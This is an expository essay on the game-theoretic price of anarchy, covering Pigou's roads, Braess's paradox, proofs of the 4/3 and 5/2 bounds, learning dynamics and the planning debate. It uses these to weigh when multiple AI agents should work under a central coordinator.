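# The price of anarchy and the case for central coordination of many AI agents

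## What the price of anarchy measures

The price of anarchy is a ratio from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It compares the outcome when many agents each pursue their own goal with the best outcome a planner could arrange for all of them together. An agent is anything that makes a choice and is affected by the result, such as a driver who picks a road, a program that sends data over a network, or an AI system that acts for a customer. Computer scientists introduced the ratio in the late 1990s, but its standard examples come from road traffic and need only school algebra.

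### Pigou's two roads

Suppose many drivers want to get from a suburb to a station, and two roads lead there. The first is long and wide and always takes 1 hour. The second is short and narrow and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes 15 minutes if a quarter of them use it and an hour if all of them do. The drivers are selfish in the technical sense that each minimises their own travel time and ignores the delay they cause the others.

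Every driver then takes the second road. As long as anyone is on the first road, the second takes less than an hour, so a driver on the first can save time by switching. Once everyone has switched, the trip takes 1 hour on either road and nobody has a reason to move. A state like this, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice, is called a Nash equilibrium, or just an equilibrium.

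Suppose a planner chooses the share x of drivers who take the short road. Drivers on the long road contribute (1 − x) × 1 to the average time and those on the short road contribute x × x, so the average is 1 − x + x² hours. It is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers still need an hour, the other half need 30 minutes, and the average falls from 60 minutes to 45. The joint choice with the lowest total cost, regardless of who bears it, is the social optimum. Dividing the equilibrium cost by the optimal cost gives 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3, so the average trip takes a third longer when drivers choose selfishly than it does at the optimum.

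The gap arises because drivers ignore the delay they cause others. When a share x of the cars is already on the short road, each newcomer saves 1 − x hours but adds a total of x hours to the trips of the cars already there. The saving is larger than the added delay until half the cars are on the short road. After that the added delay is larger, but drivers keep joining because each still saves time.

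The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described the two roads in 1920, without numbers. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald 2013) quotes the passage in full. Pigou wrote that traffic left to itself would spread until both roads were equally troublesome, that moving a few carts could greatly relieve one road while barely burdening the other, and that a well-chosen tax on the crowded road would improve matters. He used the example mainly to prove that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much. The economist Frank Knight refuted that claim in 1924, showing among other things that a private owner of the crowded road would charge the efficient price for it. Pigou dropped the example from later editions, and transport economists revived it in the 1950s. Pigou relied on a tax and Knight on a private toll, and neither proposed that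 anyone should assign carts to roads.

Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, turned the two outcomes into general criteria for how traffic divides among several routes. Under the first, all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route would be quicker. Under the second, the average journey time is as low as possible. Wardrop thought the first was "quite a likely one in practice" and the second was more efficient, because it minimises the total hours that vehicles spend on the journey. In a hypothetical example with three routes, however, he found that the second had no great advantage, so the gap between equilibrium and optimum can be too small to matter.

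### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road, the remedy for congestion that Pigou's example might suggest, can make every driver slower.

In a simplified version, two routes lead from start to finish, one through junction A and one through junction B. Each route has a narrow road, which takes x hours when a share x of all drivers uses it, and a wide road, which always takes 1 hour. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B. Drivers split evenly between the routes, so each trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours.

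Engineers now add a link from A to B that is so short and wide that it takes no time. The first driver to try it takes the narrow road to A, crosses to B and takes the other narrow road to the finish, in 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1 hour. Others follow. A narrow road never takes longer than a wide one, so the new route is never worse than the old ones, and eventually everybody takes it. The trip then takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 hours. Going back to one of the wide roads would also take 2 hours, so no driver can save time by switching alone.

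The best plan is still for nobody to use the link. If a share m of the drivers uses it and the rest split evenly, the average time is 3/2 + m²/2 hours, which is lowest when m is zero. The price of anarchy is 2 ÷ 1.5, or 4/3 again. The lecture slides *The Emerging Science of Internet and Web* (Papadimitriou, 2003) use this network with these two numbers under the title "Selfishness can hurt you!"

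Braess's own figures give a smaller ratio. In *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, the English translation by Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), six units of traffic need 83 units of time each without the extra link and 92 with it, a ratio of about 1.11. Braess also ran the same network with 2 and 20 units of traffic. In both cases the drivers' own choices produced the best flow as he measured it, by the travel time of the slowest driver. The loss therefore depends on the amount of traffic as well as on the network's layout and the agents' selfishness.

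Braess's network makes a stronger case for a planner than Pigou's. On Pigou's roads, the drivers whom the plan sends the long way gain nothing from it, and somebody has to choose them. Braess saw this difficulty in any plan that minimises average travel time, and asked in a footnote, "can one require that someone be content with a long drive" for the sake of the mean? In his own network every driver is better off under the plan, and he concluded that central control can help even those who expect to find a better route for themselves. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) compares the situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept silent. As in that game, each driver has a reason to break the agreement. A driver who leaves the plan while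 the others keep to it gets home in 1 hour instead of 1.5, so agreeing on the plan is not enough to make drivers follow it.

### The worst equilibrium and the best one

Both road examples have only one equilibrium outcome. Many games have several, so a single number requires choosing one of them. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) chose the worst in *Worst-case Equilibria*. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total cost. A value of 1 means nothing is lost, and an upper limit on the ratio covers every equilibrium the agents might reach. When agents collect value instead of bearing costs, the ratio is the worst equilibrium's value divided by the best achievable value, so it is at most 1 and lower is worse.

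Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou were thinking of the Internet, where no authority steers users and service providers towards an optimum for the whole. Computer scientists could already measure how much an algorithm loses because it lacks computing power or information about the future. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou measured the loss from a lack of coordination, using what they called the coordination ratio. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) traces the name "price of anarchy" to a 2001 work by Papadimitriou.

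Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's smallest example has two agents, each with one unit of traffic to send, and two identical links. The time on a link equals the total traffic on it. If the agents take one link each, both finish after 1 unit of time, which is the optimum. If each agent instead picks a link by tossing a coin, they share a link half the time and both need 2 units, so the expected time rises to 1.5. This is an equilibrium because both links are equally good against an opponent who tosses a coin, so neither agent can improve by changing its own choice. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou measured the outcome for society by the expected load on the busier link. They proved that, with two identical links, this load at equilibrium is never more than 3/2 of the optimum, however many agents share the links.

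The same game also has an optimal equilibrium, with one agent on each link. The price of stability is the same ratio taken for the best equilibrium instead of the worst, and here it is 1. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, describe the best equilibrium as the best solution one can propose to self-interested agents. They study agents who build a network together and share its cost, and in such games the two ratios can differ widely. Suppose ten agents each need one of two links. The cheap link costs 1 in total, the expensive one costs 10, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If all ten are on the expensive link, each pays 1. An agent that moved to the cheap link alone would also pay 1, so it has no reason to move, and the price of anarchy is 10. If all ten are on the cheap link, each pays 0.1 and the total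 is optimal, so the price of stability is 1.

For anyone considering appointing a coordinator, the difference between the two ratios matters more than either ratio alone. The ten agents on the expensive link need only an announcement that they all hear and believe. On Pigou's and Braess's roads, however, both ratios are 4/3, and a planner who can only propose routes cannot get well-informed, selfish drivers to do better than they already do. Improving on that requires someone to restrict the drivers' choices or change what those choices cost.

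The maximum loss depends on how delays grow with use. According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any road network where travel times rise linearly with traffic, while steeper curves allow much larger ratios. The 4/3 limit assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) gives a limit of 5/2 for a finite number of agents that each make a noticeable difference.

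### Selfish agents and decentralised decisions

The word "anarchy" combines selfishness and decentralisation, which a group of agents can have separately. Agents are selfish if each pursues its own goal rather than a shared one. A system is decentralised if agents make their own decisions, and centralised if one coordinator assigns actions to many agents. AI systems can have both properties, either one, or neither.

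| | Agents make their own decisions | A central coordinator assigns actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Each agent has its own goal** | Shopping agents for rival customers compete for the same delivery slots | A platform assigns jobs to the agents of competing firms |
| **Agents share a goal** | One company's coding agents pick tasks from a common list | An orchestrator, a language model that splits a job and assigns and checks the parts, directs its subagents |

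Unlike the shopping agents and the drivers in the road examples, the coding agents have nothing to gain at each other's expense, but they can lose time in much the same way. If two coding agents each choose at random between two equally long tasks, half the time they both do the same task and the other task has to wait. The expected time is 1.5 times the optimum, as with the two links, and neither agent can shorten it by changing only its own choice. The price of anarchy can therefore exceed 1 even when no agent is selfish.

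A shared goal does guarantee a price of stability of 1. If every agent's own cost is the total cost, no agent can improve on the social optimum by switching, because any improvement would push the total below its minimum. The optimum is therefore always an equilibrium, but the agents still have to find it together. Two coding agents can do this by marking a task as taken when they start it. Drivers who cared about everyone's average time would stop joining Pigou's short road once half of them were on it, without anyone directing them.

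Agents can still be selfish under central assignment. A firm that wants the best-paid jobs on the platform has a reason to let its agent overstate its skills or hide how busy it is, and the platform then bases its schedule on false reports. An orchestrator whose subagents share its goal avoids this problem, but it can still split a job badly or miss an error in the work they return. The price of anarchy measures neither kind of loss, because it compares the agents' equilibrium with the choice of an ideal planner who knows every cost, makes no mistakes and takes no payment.

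A ratio above 1 means that a better joint choice exists, but a real coordinator would still have to find that choice and get the agents to follow it. Milder remedies also exist. A toll worth half an hour on Braess's link, for example, would bring selfish drivers back to the 1.5-hour trip while leaving them free to choose their routes. When does a gap between equilibrium and optimum justify putting many agents under one central coordinator?

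## How the bounds are proved and where they stop

An upper bound on the price of anarchy limits what any coordinator could save. If the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3 in some class of games, even a perfect coordinator cannot cut the total cost in any of those games by more than a quarter. One proof can cover every road network with a given kind of delay, whatever its layout. The proofs are short, and they show which assumptions the result needs. Some of those assumptions fail in ordinary conditions, such as when a queue is nearly full.

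### The 4/3 bound for linear delays

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) first proved the bound, and *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) shortened the proof to a few lines. Suppose the travel time on each road, in hours, is a times its traffic plus b, where a and b are not negative and may differ from road to road. Let x be the traffic on a road at equilibrium and y the traffic a planner would put there. The total cost at equilibrium, C(x), is the sum of (ax + b)x over all roads, and the planner's total, C(y), is the sum of (ay + b)y.

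Now freeze every travel time at its equilibrium value, as if roads no longer reacted to traffic. At these times every driver is already on a quickest route, so moving the drivers to the planner's routes cannot lower the total:

C(x) ≤ the sum of (ax + b)y over all roads.

The frozen times are wrong for the planner's traffic, because a road that carries fewer cars would speed up. The next step limits the error. A square is never negative, so (y − x/2)² ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives

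xy ≤ y² + x²/4.

Multiplying by a and adding by to both sides gives (ax + b)y ≤ (ay + b)y + ax²/4. Over all roads, the first term on the right adds up to C(y). The second adds up to at most a quarter of C(x), since ax² is never more than (ax + b)x. Together with the first inequality this means

C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4,

so three quarters of C(x) is at most C(y), and C(x) is at most 4/3 of C(y).

On Pigou's roads, every step of this proof is an equality, because the planner puts exactly half the equilibrium traffic on the short road, which makes the square zero, and the short road has no fixed delay b. Braess's narrow roads meet the same two conditions, so both examples reach the bound and no network with linear delays can be worse. Many networks are better. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that the equilibrium is optimal if every delay is proportional to traffic (b = 0). The full loss of a third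 requires some roads whose delay comes entirely from traffic and others whose delay is fixed.

The original proof is longer but makes it easier to see why the optimal total travel time cannot fall below three quarters of the equilibrium total. Roughgarden and Tardos send the traffic in two halves. The first half contributes at least a quarter of the equilibrium total however it is routed, and the second half adds at least another half. On Pigou's roads, the first half of the drivers take the short road for 30 minutes each, which contributes 1/4 of an hour to the average. Each further driver adds a full hour to the total on either road, so the second half contributes the remaining 1/2 hour to the average.

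### Steeper delays

The loss can be larger when delays rise faster than in proportion to traffic. Suppose Pigou's short road takes x^d hours instead of x. At equilibrium everyone still uses it, and the trip takes an hour. If a planner sends a fraction x of the drivers down the short road, the average trip takes 1 − x + x^(d+1) hours, which is lowest at x = (d+1)^(−1/d). With d = 4, the planner sends about a third of the drivers the long way, and the trip for the other two thirds drops from 60 minutes to 12.

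| Degree d | Drivers on the short road at the optimum | Average trip at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45.0 minutes | 1.333 |
| 2 | 58% | 36.9 minutes | 1.626 |
| 3 | 63% | 31.7 minutes | 1.896 |
| 4 | 67% | 27.9 minutes | 2.151 |
| 10 | 79% | 17.1 minutes | 3.51 |

These two roads are again the worst case. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that no network does worse if its delays are polynomials of degree at most d without negative coefficients. The price of anarchy for the whole class is

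1 / (1 − β), where β = d / (d+1)^(1 + 1/d).

It grows roughly in proportion to d/ln d, without limit.

The number β replaces the 1/4 in the proof for linear delays. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2008), in *A geometric approach to the price of anarchy in nonatomic congestion games*, explain it with a graph of a road's delay against its traffic. The road's equilibrium cost is a rectangle as wide as the traffic and as high as the delay. The error from freezing the travel times is a smaller rectangle that shares the large one's upper left corner and has its lower right corner on the delay curve. β is the largest fraction of the large rectangle that the smaller one can fill. That fraction is at most a quarter if the delay curve is a straight line, but it can be much more if the curve stays low and then rises steeply.

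Degree 4 matters because transport planners commonly model road delays with polynomials of that degree, as the US Bureau of Public Roads recommended in 1964. But the bound of 2.151 allows for roads that take no time when empty. Correa and colleagues calculated that if no road takes more than twice as long at equilibrium as when empty, β halves and the bound falls to 1.365. In Pigou's linear example, changing the short road's travel time to (1 + x)/2 hours lowers the ratio from 4/3 to 8/7. For delay curves of any shape, the ratio cannot exceed the largest factor by which congestion slows any road, so it is at most 2 if congestion no more than doubles each road's travel time.

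### Queues and roads near capacity

The delay on a data link or a server has no upper limit as traffic approaches capacity. In the standard model, known as the M/M/1 queue, requests arrive at random and one server handles them one at a time. The average delay is 1/(u − x), where u is the capacity and x the traffic. Roughgarden found that the price of anarchy in networks of such queues is

½ (1 + √(u / (u − R))),

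where R is the largest total traffic and u the smallest capacity of any link. It is 1.21 when R is half of u, 2.08 at 90% and 5.5 at 99%, and it grows without limit as R approaches u.

The price of anarchy is 5.5 in a small example with two parallel links. One is a queue with capacity 1, and the other is a slow link that always takes 100 units of time. Many small agents together send 0.99 units of traffic. If all of it goes through the queue, the delay there is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so no agent gains by switching, and the total delay is 0.99 × 100 = 99. If a planner moves one eleventh of the traffic, 0.09 units, to the slow link, the delay in the queue falls to 10. The total falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.09 × 100 = 18, and the diverted agents are no worse off because their delay is still 100.

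Strict capacity limits can remove the bound even when delays are linear. Correa and colleagues showed this with a version of Braess's network in which each narrow road has room for only half the drivers and a direct road from start to finish always takes M hours. In one equilibrium, half the drivers take both narrow roads and the link between them, a trip of 1 hour. The narrow roads are then full, so the other half have to take the direct road. The average trip takes (M + 1)/2 hours, compared with 1.5 hours if the drivers split evenly between the two original routes. With M = 5 the ratio is 2, and it grows without limit as M increases.

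The even split is also an equilibrium here, since both narrow roads are full and nobody can switch to the link. Correa and colleagues proved that in every network with linear delays and capacity limits, the best equilibrium has at most 4/3 times the optimal total delay. The 4/3 bound therefore still holds for the price of stability under capacity limits, but not for the price of anarchy. This is a reason to prefer a coordinator who helps agents reach a good equilibrium over one who assigns every route.

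### Comparing with twice the traffic

Roughgarden and Tardos also proved a bound that holds however steeply delays rise with traffic, as long as they change continuously and more traffic never makes a road faster. The total travel time of selfish traffic is at most what it would be if a planner optimally routed twice as much traffic on the same roads.

Freezing the travel times at their equilibrium values proves this too. At those times, the total travel time for twice the traffic is at least 2C(x), because no route is quicker than the ones selfish drivers already use. The frozen times can overstate the true total only on roads where the planner puts less traffic than the equilibrium does, and the error on each such road is at most that road's total travel time at equilibrium. These errors add up to at most C(x), so the true total for the doubled traffic is at least 2C(x) − C(x) = C(x).

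On Pigou's roads the selfish total is 1. With two units of traffic, the planner sends half a unit down the short road and 1.5 units down the long one, for a total of 1/4 + 3/2 = 1.75. When delays are linear, a quarter more traffic is enough to guarantee that the planner's total is at least the selfish total, according to Correa and colleagues. No smaller increase would be enough, because with 1.25 units on Pigou's roads the planner sends half a unit down the short road and 0.75 units down the long one, for a total of 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, exactly the selfish total. Steeper delays bring the required factor closer to 2. If the short road takes x^100 hours, the planner's total for two units is only about 1.05.

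For a network of queues, the theorem implies that selfishly routed traffic on links of double capacity has no more total delay than the same traffic routed optimally on the original links. This is because a link with double the capacity carries twice the traffic at half the delay. An operator can therefore match perfect coordination by doubling capacity, which may or may not be cheaper than coordinating the traffic.

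The guarantee can fail when a few large agents must each send all their traffic along a single route. Roughgarden and Tardos showed that, for any number of agents, there is a network in which two selfish agents cause more total delay than a planner would when routing that many agents of the same size.

### Smoothness and the 5/2 bound

Many proofs for a finite number of agents share one form, which Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, calls a smoothness argument. Take any two joint choices, s and s*. Let each agent in turn switch alone from its part in s to its part in s*, while all the others stay with s, and add up the costs that the switching agents would bear. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if this sum is never more than

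λC(s*) + μC(s),

whichever s and s* one picks. Small constants mean that the agents cannot impose very large costs on one another.

The bound follows at once. Let s be an equilibrium and s* the social optimum. No agent gains by switching alone, so C(s) is at most the sum of the switching agents' costs, and therefore C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s). If μ is below 1, rearranging gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*).

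*Learning in Games* (2016) notes that the traffic proof fits this form with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4. The bound is then 1 ÷ (1 − 1/4), which is again 4/3.

Now consider a congestion game, meaning a game in which the cost of a resource depends on how many agents use it. Suppose x agents use a resource in s and y agents use it in s*. An agent that switches to the resource finds up to x + 1 users there, counting itself. The proof for linear costs therefore needs a limit on y(x + 1) instead of yx. Roughgarden uses an inequality that George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias found:

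y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x².

The inequality holds for all whole numbers from zero up but fails for some fractions, such as x = 1.5 with y = 1. Multiplying it by a, adding b·y to both sides and summing over the resources, as before, shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The price of anarchy is then at most (5/3) ÷ (2/3) = 5/2.

The extra 1 accounts for the difference from 4/3. A single car adds almost nothing to the delay on a road it joins, but a large agent has to count its own load on any resource it moves to, and this can keep it in a bad arrangement that small agents would leave.

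Three agents are enough to reach a ratio of 5/2. Each agent owns two machines, G and H, and using a machine takes as many hours as it has users. The agents are arranged in a circle. Each can do its work either on its own two machines, or on the next agent's G together with the H machines of both other agents. If all three use their own machines, each spends 1 + 1 = 2 hours. If all three choose the other option, every G has one user and every H has two, so each agent spends 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 hours. If one agent then switched back to its own machines, it would share its G with one other agent and its H with two, and would spend 2 + 3 = 5 hours. No agent gains by switching alone, so all three can stay with the second option, for a total of 15 hours instead of 6.

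The worst case for large agents grows exponentially with the degree d of the cost functions, much faster than for traffic made up of tiny agents, but it still does not depend on the number of agents or the size of the network. Smoothness also applies to games in which agents collect value instead of bearing costs, and *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) surveys its use for auctions.

### Agents that learn

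Equilibrium is a demanding assumption because an equilibrium can be hard to compute, and agents that keep reacting to one another may never reach one. But the smoothness proof uses equilibrium only to establish that no agent would do better by switching to its part in the optimum. Agents with low regret satisfy nearly the same condition on average.

An agent's regret is how much it would have gained by playing its best fixed choice throughout. Suppose the agents play many rounds, and their regrets add up to r per round. Had each agent alone stuck to its part in s* while the others played as they did, the agents' average costs could have been lower by at most r in total. Smoothness limits those hypothetical costs in every round, so the same rearrangement gives

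average cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*) + r/(1 − μ).

In the game with three agents and six machines, the optimal total is 6 hours, so the first term is 15. If the regrets add up to 0.6 hours per round, the average total is at most 15.9 hours. Several simple learning algorithms guarantee that an agent's regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the second term shrinks with it. Roughgarden points out that the bound holds whenever regret is low, "whatever the reason", so nobody needs to know which algorithm the agents use.

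Agents can have low regret and still play badly. In another of Roughgarden's examples, four agents choose among six resources, and each pays the number of users on its resource. On separate resources they would pay 1 each. Suppose instead that all four always use either the three even-numbered or the three odd-numbered resources, with two agents sharing one resource and the other two each alone, and that every such arrangement occurs equally often. Each agent then pays 1.5 on average. An agent that stayed on any one resource would also average 1.5, so no agent has any regret, although the total is 50% above the optimum. An agent could do better only by noticing the pattern and moving to an empty neighbouring resource each time.

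A weaker bound holds when agents only come close to their best choice. If each agent's cost is at most a fraction ε higher than it would be after its best switch, the bound for linear congestion games with a finite number of agents rises from 5/2 to (5 + 5ε)/(2 − ε). The bound is 2.89 when ε is 10% and 5 when ε is 50%. Once ε reaches 200%, this formula gives no bound.

The guarantee does not cover other ways of adapting. One is fictitious play, in which each agent responds to how often the others have made each choice so far. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* lists it among the methods that do not always achieve low regret. Another is for agents to take turns switching to whatever is best for them at the moment. Roughgarden cites a game by Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta in which k agents doing this only ever reach outcomes worth 1/k of the optimum, although every equilibrium of such a game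 is worth at least half the optimum. The standard result also assumes that the same agents, with the same preferences, play in every round. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) extends it to preferences that change at random from round to round.

Some games have no smoothness proof. When agents build a network by choosing their own links, one agent's switch can cut the network in two and make costs unlimited, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness inequality. Researchers have bounded the equilibria of such games by other methods, but those bounds need not extend to learning agents. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) develops a more general inequality whose bounds do extend to them, and *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) describes a further refinement that can tighten the results.

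### What a worst-case ratio leaves out

Roughgarden concludes in the slides *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that centralised control brings little benefit where the price of anarchy is small. A low bound is therefore evidence against a coordinator. If drivers in a road network with linear delays are at equilibrium, a coordinator can reduce their total delay by at most a quarter, so it does net harm if its own overhead and mistakes add more than that.

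The 5/2 bound means that a coordinator might save up to 60% in some linear congestion game, but the saving in a particular game may be zero. Even in the game with three agents and six machines, the optimum is also an equilibrium. If one agent alone switched away from it, that agent's delay would rise from 2 to 6, so agents that start on their own machines stay at the optimum without a coordinator. For roads with degree-4 delays the bound is 2.151, but the largest ratio that Correa and colleagues report from a set of computer studies of realistic networks is 1.15. *When is selfish routing bad?* notes that empirical studies find ratios close to 1 in both light and heavy traffic. Only comparing a system's actual outcome with the best achievable one can establish that a coordinator could improve it.

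Agents can also do worse than the bound if they are neither near an equilibrium nor low in regret. Experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents meet either condition.

Finally, the ratio compares only total travel time. On Pigou's roads with degree-4 delays it is 2.15, but two thirds of the drivers take five times as long at equilibrium as under the planner's routes, 60 minutes instead of 12. The other third take 60 minutes either way.

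## The case for a central coordinator

To get from a price of anarchy above 1 to the conclusion that many agents should work under a real coordinator, an advocate has to establish five premises:

1. Each agent acts on its own goal, or only on the information it has locally.
2. The result is costly compared with the best achievable one.
3. A coordinator can compute a better plan with the information it has.
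4. The agents comply with the plan.
5. The gain exceeds the coordinator's own costs and risks.

Pigou's two roads show how strong the argument is when all five hold. The planner needs to know only how travel time on each road depends on traffic, and if drivers go where the planner sends them, nobody is worse off than before. The plan is worth having as long as the 15 minutes it saves on the average trip outweighs the effort of running it.

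### Losses that agents cannot repair alone

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that an intelligent agent that safely reaches its own goals may be unable to cooperate with others on the goals of the whole system. Two coding agents, for example, could still pick the same task even if both got better at coding.

On Pigou's roads, there is no better equilibrium for a coordinator to announce, so someone has to keep half the drivers off the short road, by an order or by a charge. On Braess's network, a coordinator can close the link that makes everyone worse off. But that takes a single decision, after which the drivers can go on choosing their own routes.

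### Agents that settle late or never

The price of anarchy measures the loss at equilibrium, and agents can do worse before they get there. Suppose two identical roads lead to the station, and each takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it. At equilibrium, half the drivers take each road and the trip takes 30 minutes. This is also the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. Now suppose every driver takes the road that was quicker yesterday. If they all start on the left road, they all switch to the right road the next day and back to the left the day after, and every trip takes an hour. A coordinator could halve the travel time, even though the equilibrium is optimal.

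Drivers who switch one at a time avoid this. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Giannakopoulos, 2023) explains that Rosenthal's work from the 1970s implies that in every congestion game, agents who move one at a time, each to lower its own cost, end in an equilibrium. The proof gives each arrangement of the agents a number called its potential. A resource with three users adds to the potential its cost with one user, plus its cost with two, plus its cost with three. Suppose three agents share a link whose cost equals the number of users, while an identical link is empty. The potential is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If one agent moves to the empty link, its own cost falls from 3 to 1, and the potential falls from 6 to (1 + 2) + 1 = 4, so both fall by 2. The two changes are always equal, so every move that helps the agent making it lowers the potential. There are only finitely many arrangements,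 so the moves must stop.

The agents may take a very long time to stop changing their choices. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar showed in 2004 that the number of moves can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Skopalik and Vöcking later showed the same for agents that stop once they are within a fixed factor of their best choice. If the number of moves doubled with each additional agent, 50 agents making a combined thousand moves a second could need more than 35,000 years. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) describes congestion games in which the number of moves can grow exponentially whatever order the agents move in. When each agent has its own delay function for the same resource, the agents can even cycle through the same choices without settling, according to *On the Convergence Time of the Best Response Dynamics in Player-specific Congestion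 Games* (2008).

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding an equilibrium of these games is intractable in general, even if agents may randomise. They ask why selfish agents should be expected to reach an equilibrium if a specially designed central algorithm cannot find one. An advocate of central control can use this result, because a coordinator that can hold agents to a plan needs only a plan that improves on what they are doing, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

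Other results suggest that slow convergence is less of a problem. Giannakopoulos proved that the expected number of moves is no longer exponential if small random changes affect all the costs and agents move only when they gain more than a set percentage. It then grows at most roughly with the square of the number of agents and the cube of the number of resources. *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2008) notes that agents also settle quickly if each uses just one resource at a time. *On the Impact of Fair Best Response Dynamics* (2011) cites a result that n agents reach a reasonably efficient state after a number of moves proportional to n log log n, if each agent moves exactly once in every n moves. That is barely more than a constant number of moves per agent. Taking turns requires some coordination, but much less than having a coordinator assign every action.

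The smoothness bounds hold for agents with low regret even if they never reach an equilibrium. The drivers who keep switching roads together have high regret, since any one of them could have averaged 30 minutes by staying on the same road. Slow convergence is therefore a reason to use a coordinator only when the agents adapt badly.

### Computing the plan

Economists argued about whether a central planner could compute a good plan long before anyone defined the price of anarchy. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reviews the debate. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners, without market prices for machines and materials, could not tell which way of making something was cheapest. On the usual account, Friedrich Hayek retreated in 1935 to the weaker claim that planners could not in practice solve all the equations. The Polish economist Oskar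 Lange replied that planners did not need to solve them. A planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever was in short supply and lowering the price of whatever was in surplus.

Nearly thirty years later, Lange wrote that he would put the equations on an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. He regarded the market as an old computing device that works slowly, swings back and forth and may never converge. This extends the earlier objection about slow convergence to a whole economy. Lange conceded that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, and he left those to the market.

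Cottrell and Cockshott estimated how long the computation would take. They proposed to plan by the labour that goes into each product, including the labour in its inputs. Suppose a tonne of steel takes 1 hour of direct work and 0.2 tonnes of coal, while a tonne of coal takes 2 hours and 0.1 tonnes of steel. Each total depends on the other. But one can start with the direct labour, 1 and 2 hours, and recalculate: the first round gives 1.4 and 2.1 hours and the second 1.42 and 2.14, already close to the exact answer of 1.43 and 2.14. For an economy with 10 million products, Cottrell and Cockshott calculated these times on a supercomputer of the mid-1980s:

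| Method | Elementary calculations | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Solve all the equations exactly | 10²¹ | 1.5 million years |
| Recalculate 20 times | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 years |
| Recalculate 20 times, using only the 100 or so direct inputs of each product | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 17 minutes |

All three rows use the same machine, so the whole improvement comes from better algorithms. An argument that a planning problem is too big to compute can therefore go out of date quickly.

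The calculation, however, starts from known figures for every product. Cottrell and Cockshott don't discuss how to gather those figures, referring instead to their earlier proposal for a network of cheap personal computers in enterprises. Defenders of Mises reply that the difficulty was always in setting up the equations, not solving them. Cottrell and Cockshott also acknowledge that defining a true optimum for a whole society is "a notoriously difficult if not chimerical task", which makes it much harder than the task of a traffic planner, who only has to add up minutes.

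A coordinator with poor information can do worse than anarchy. Suppose roadworks double the time on Pigou's long road to 2 hours, and the drivers know this but the planner does not. If the drivers choose for themselves, they all take the short road and need 60 minutes each, which is now the lowest possible average. If the planner still sends half of them down the long road, those drivers need 2 hours and the rest need 30 minutes, for an average of 75 minutes.

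### Fairness, safety and stopping

A coordinator can also pursue aims that the price of anarchy leaves out, such as fairness. On Pigou's roads, a planner can make the same half of the drivers take the long road every day or have the two halves take turns. The average trip is 45 minutes either way, but every driver averages 45 minutes over two days only if the halves take turns.

Safety is a stronger reason for control where agents can physically collide. In the automated warehouses of Ocado, a British grocery and technology company, robots move crates on a grid. According to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*, each robot gets clearance to move to a particular place, and another may enter a square only after the first has reported it clear. The robots therefore do not collide even if one breaks down. A controller that issues all the clearances can also stop the whole fleet by withholding them.

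Fairness does not always require a central coordinator. In *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026), each agent has several possible plans for itself, and the agents exchange information and revise their choices together. Their common objective gives separate weights to inefficiency, average discomfort and unfairness. This approach depends on agents being willing to cooperate, and selfish drivers are not. An emergency stop is harder to leave to the agents because it has to work on a malfunctioning agent.

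### Control towers and commanders

People who build coordinated systems often compare them to traffic control. In *The power of collaboration*, Arora and Kreidieh (2026), writing for Google Research, ask whether road traffic could be managed as a whole, the way aviation manages airspace. They write that ground transport has lacked "a physical control tower" and that digital platforms could bring more coordination. Google's trial in ten US cities was much milder than air traffic control, since Google Maps only recommended different routes, and did so on fewer than 2% of the trips it observed.

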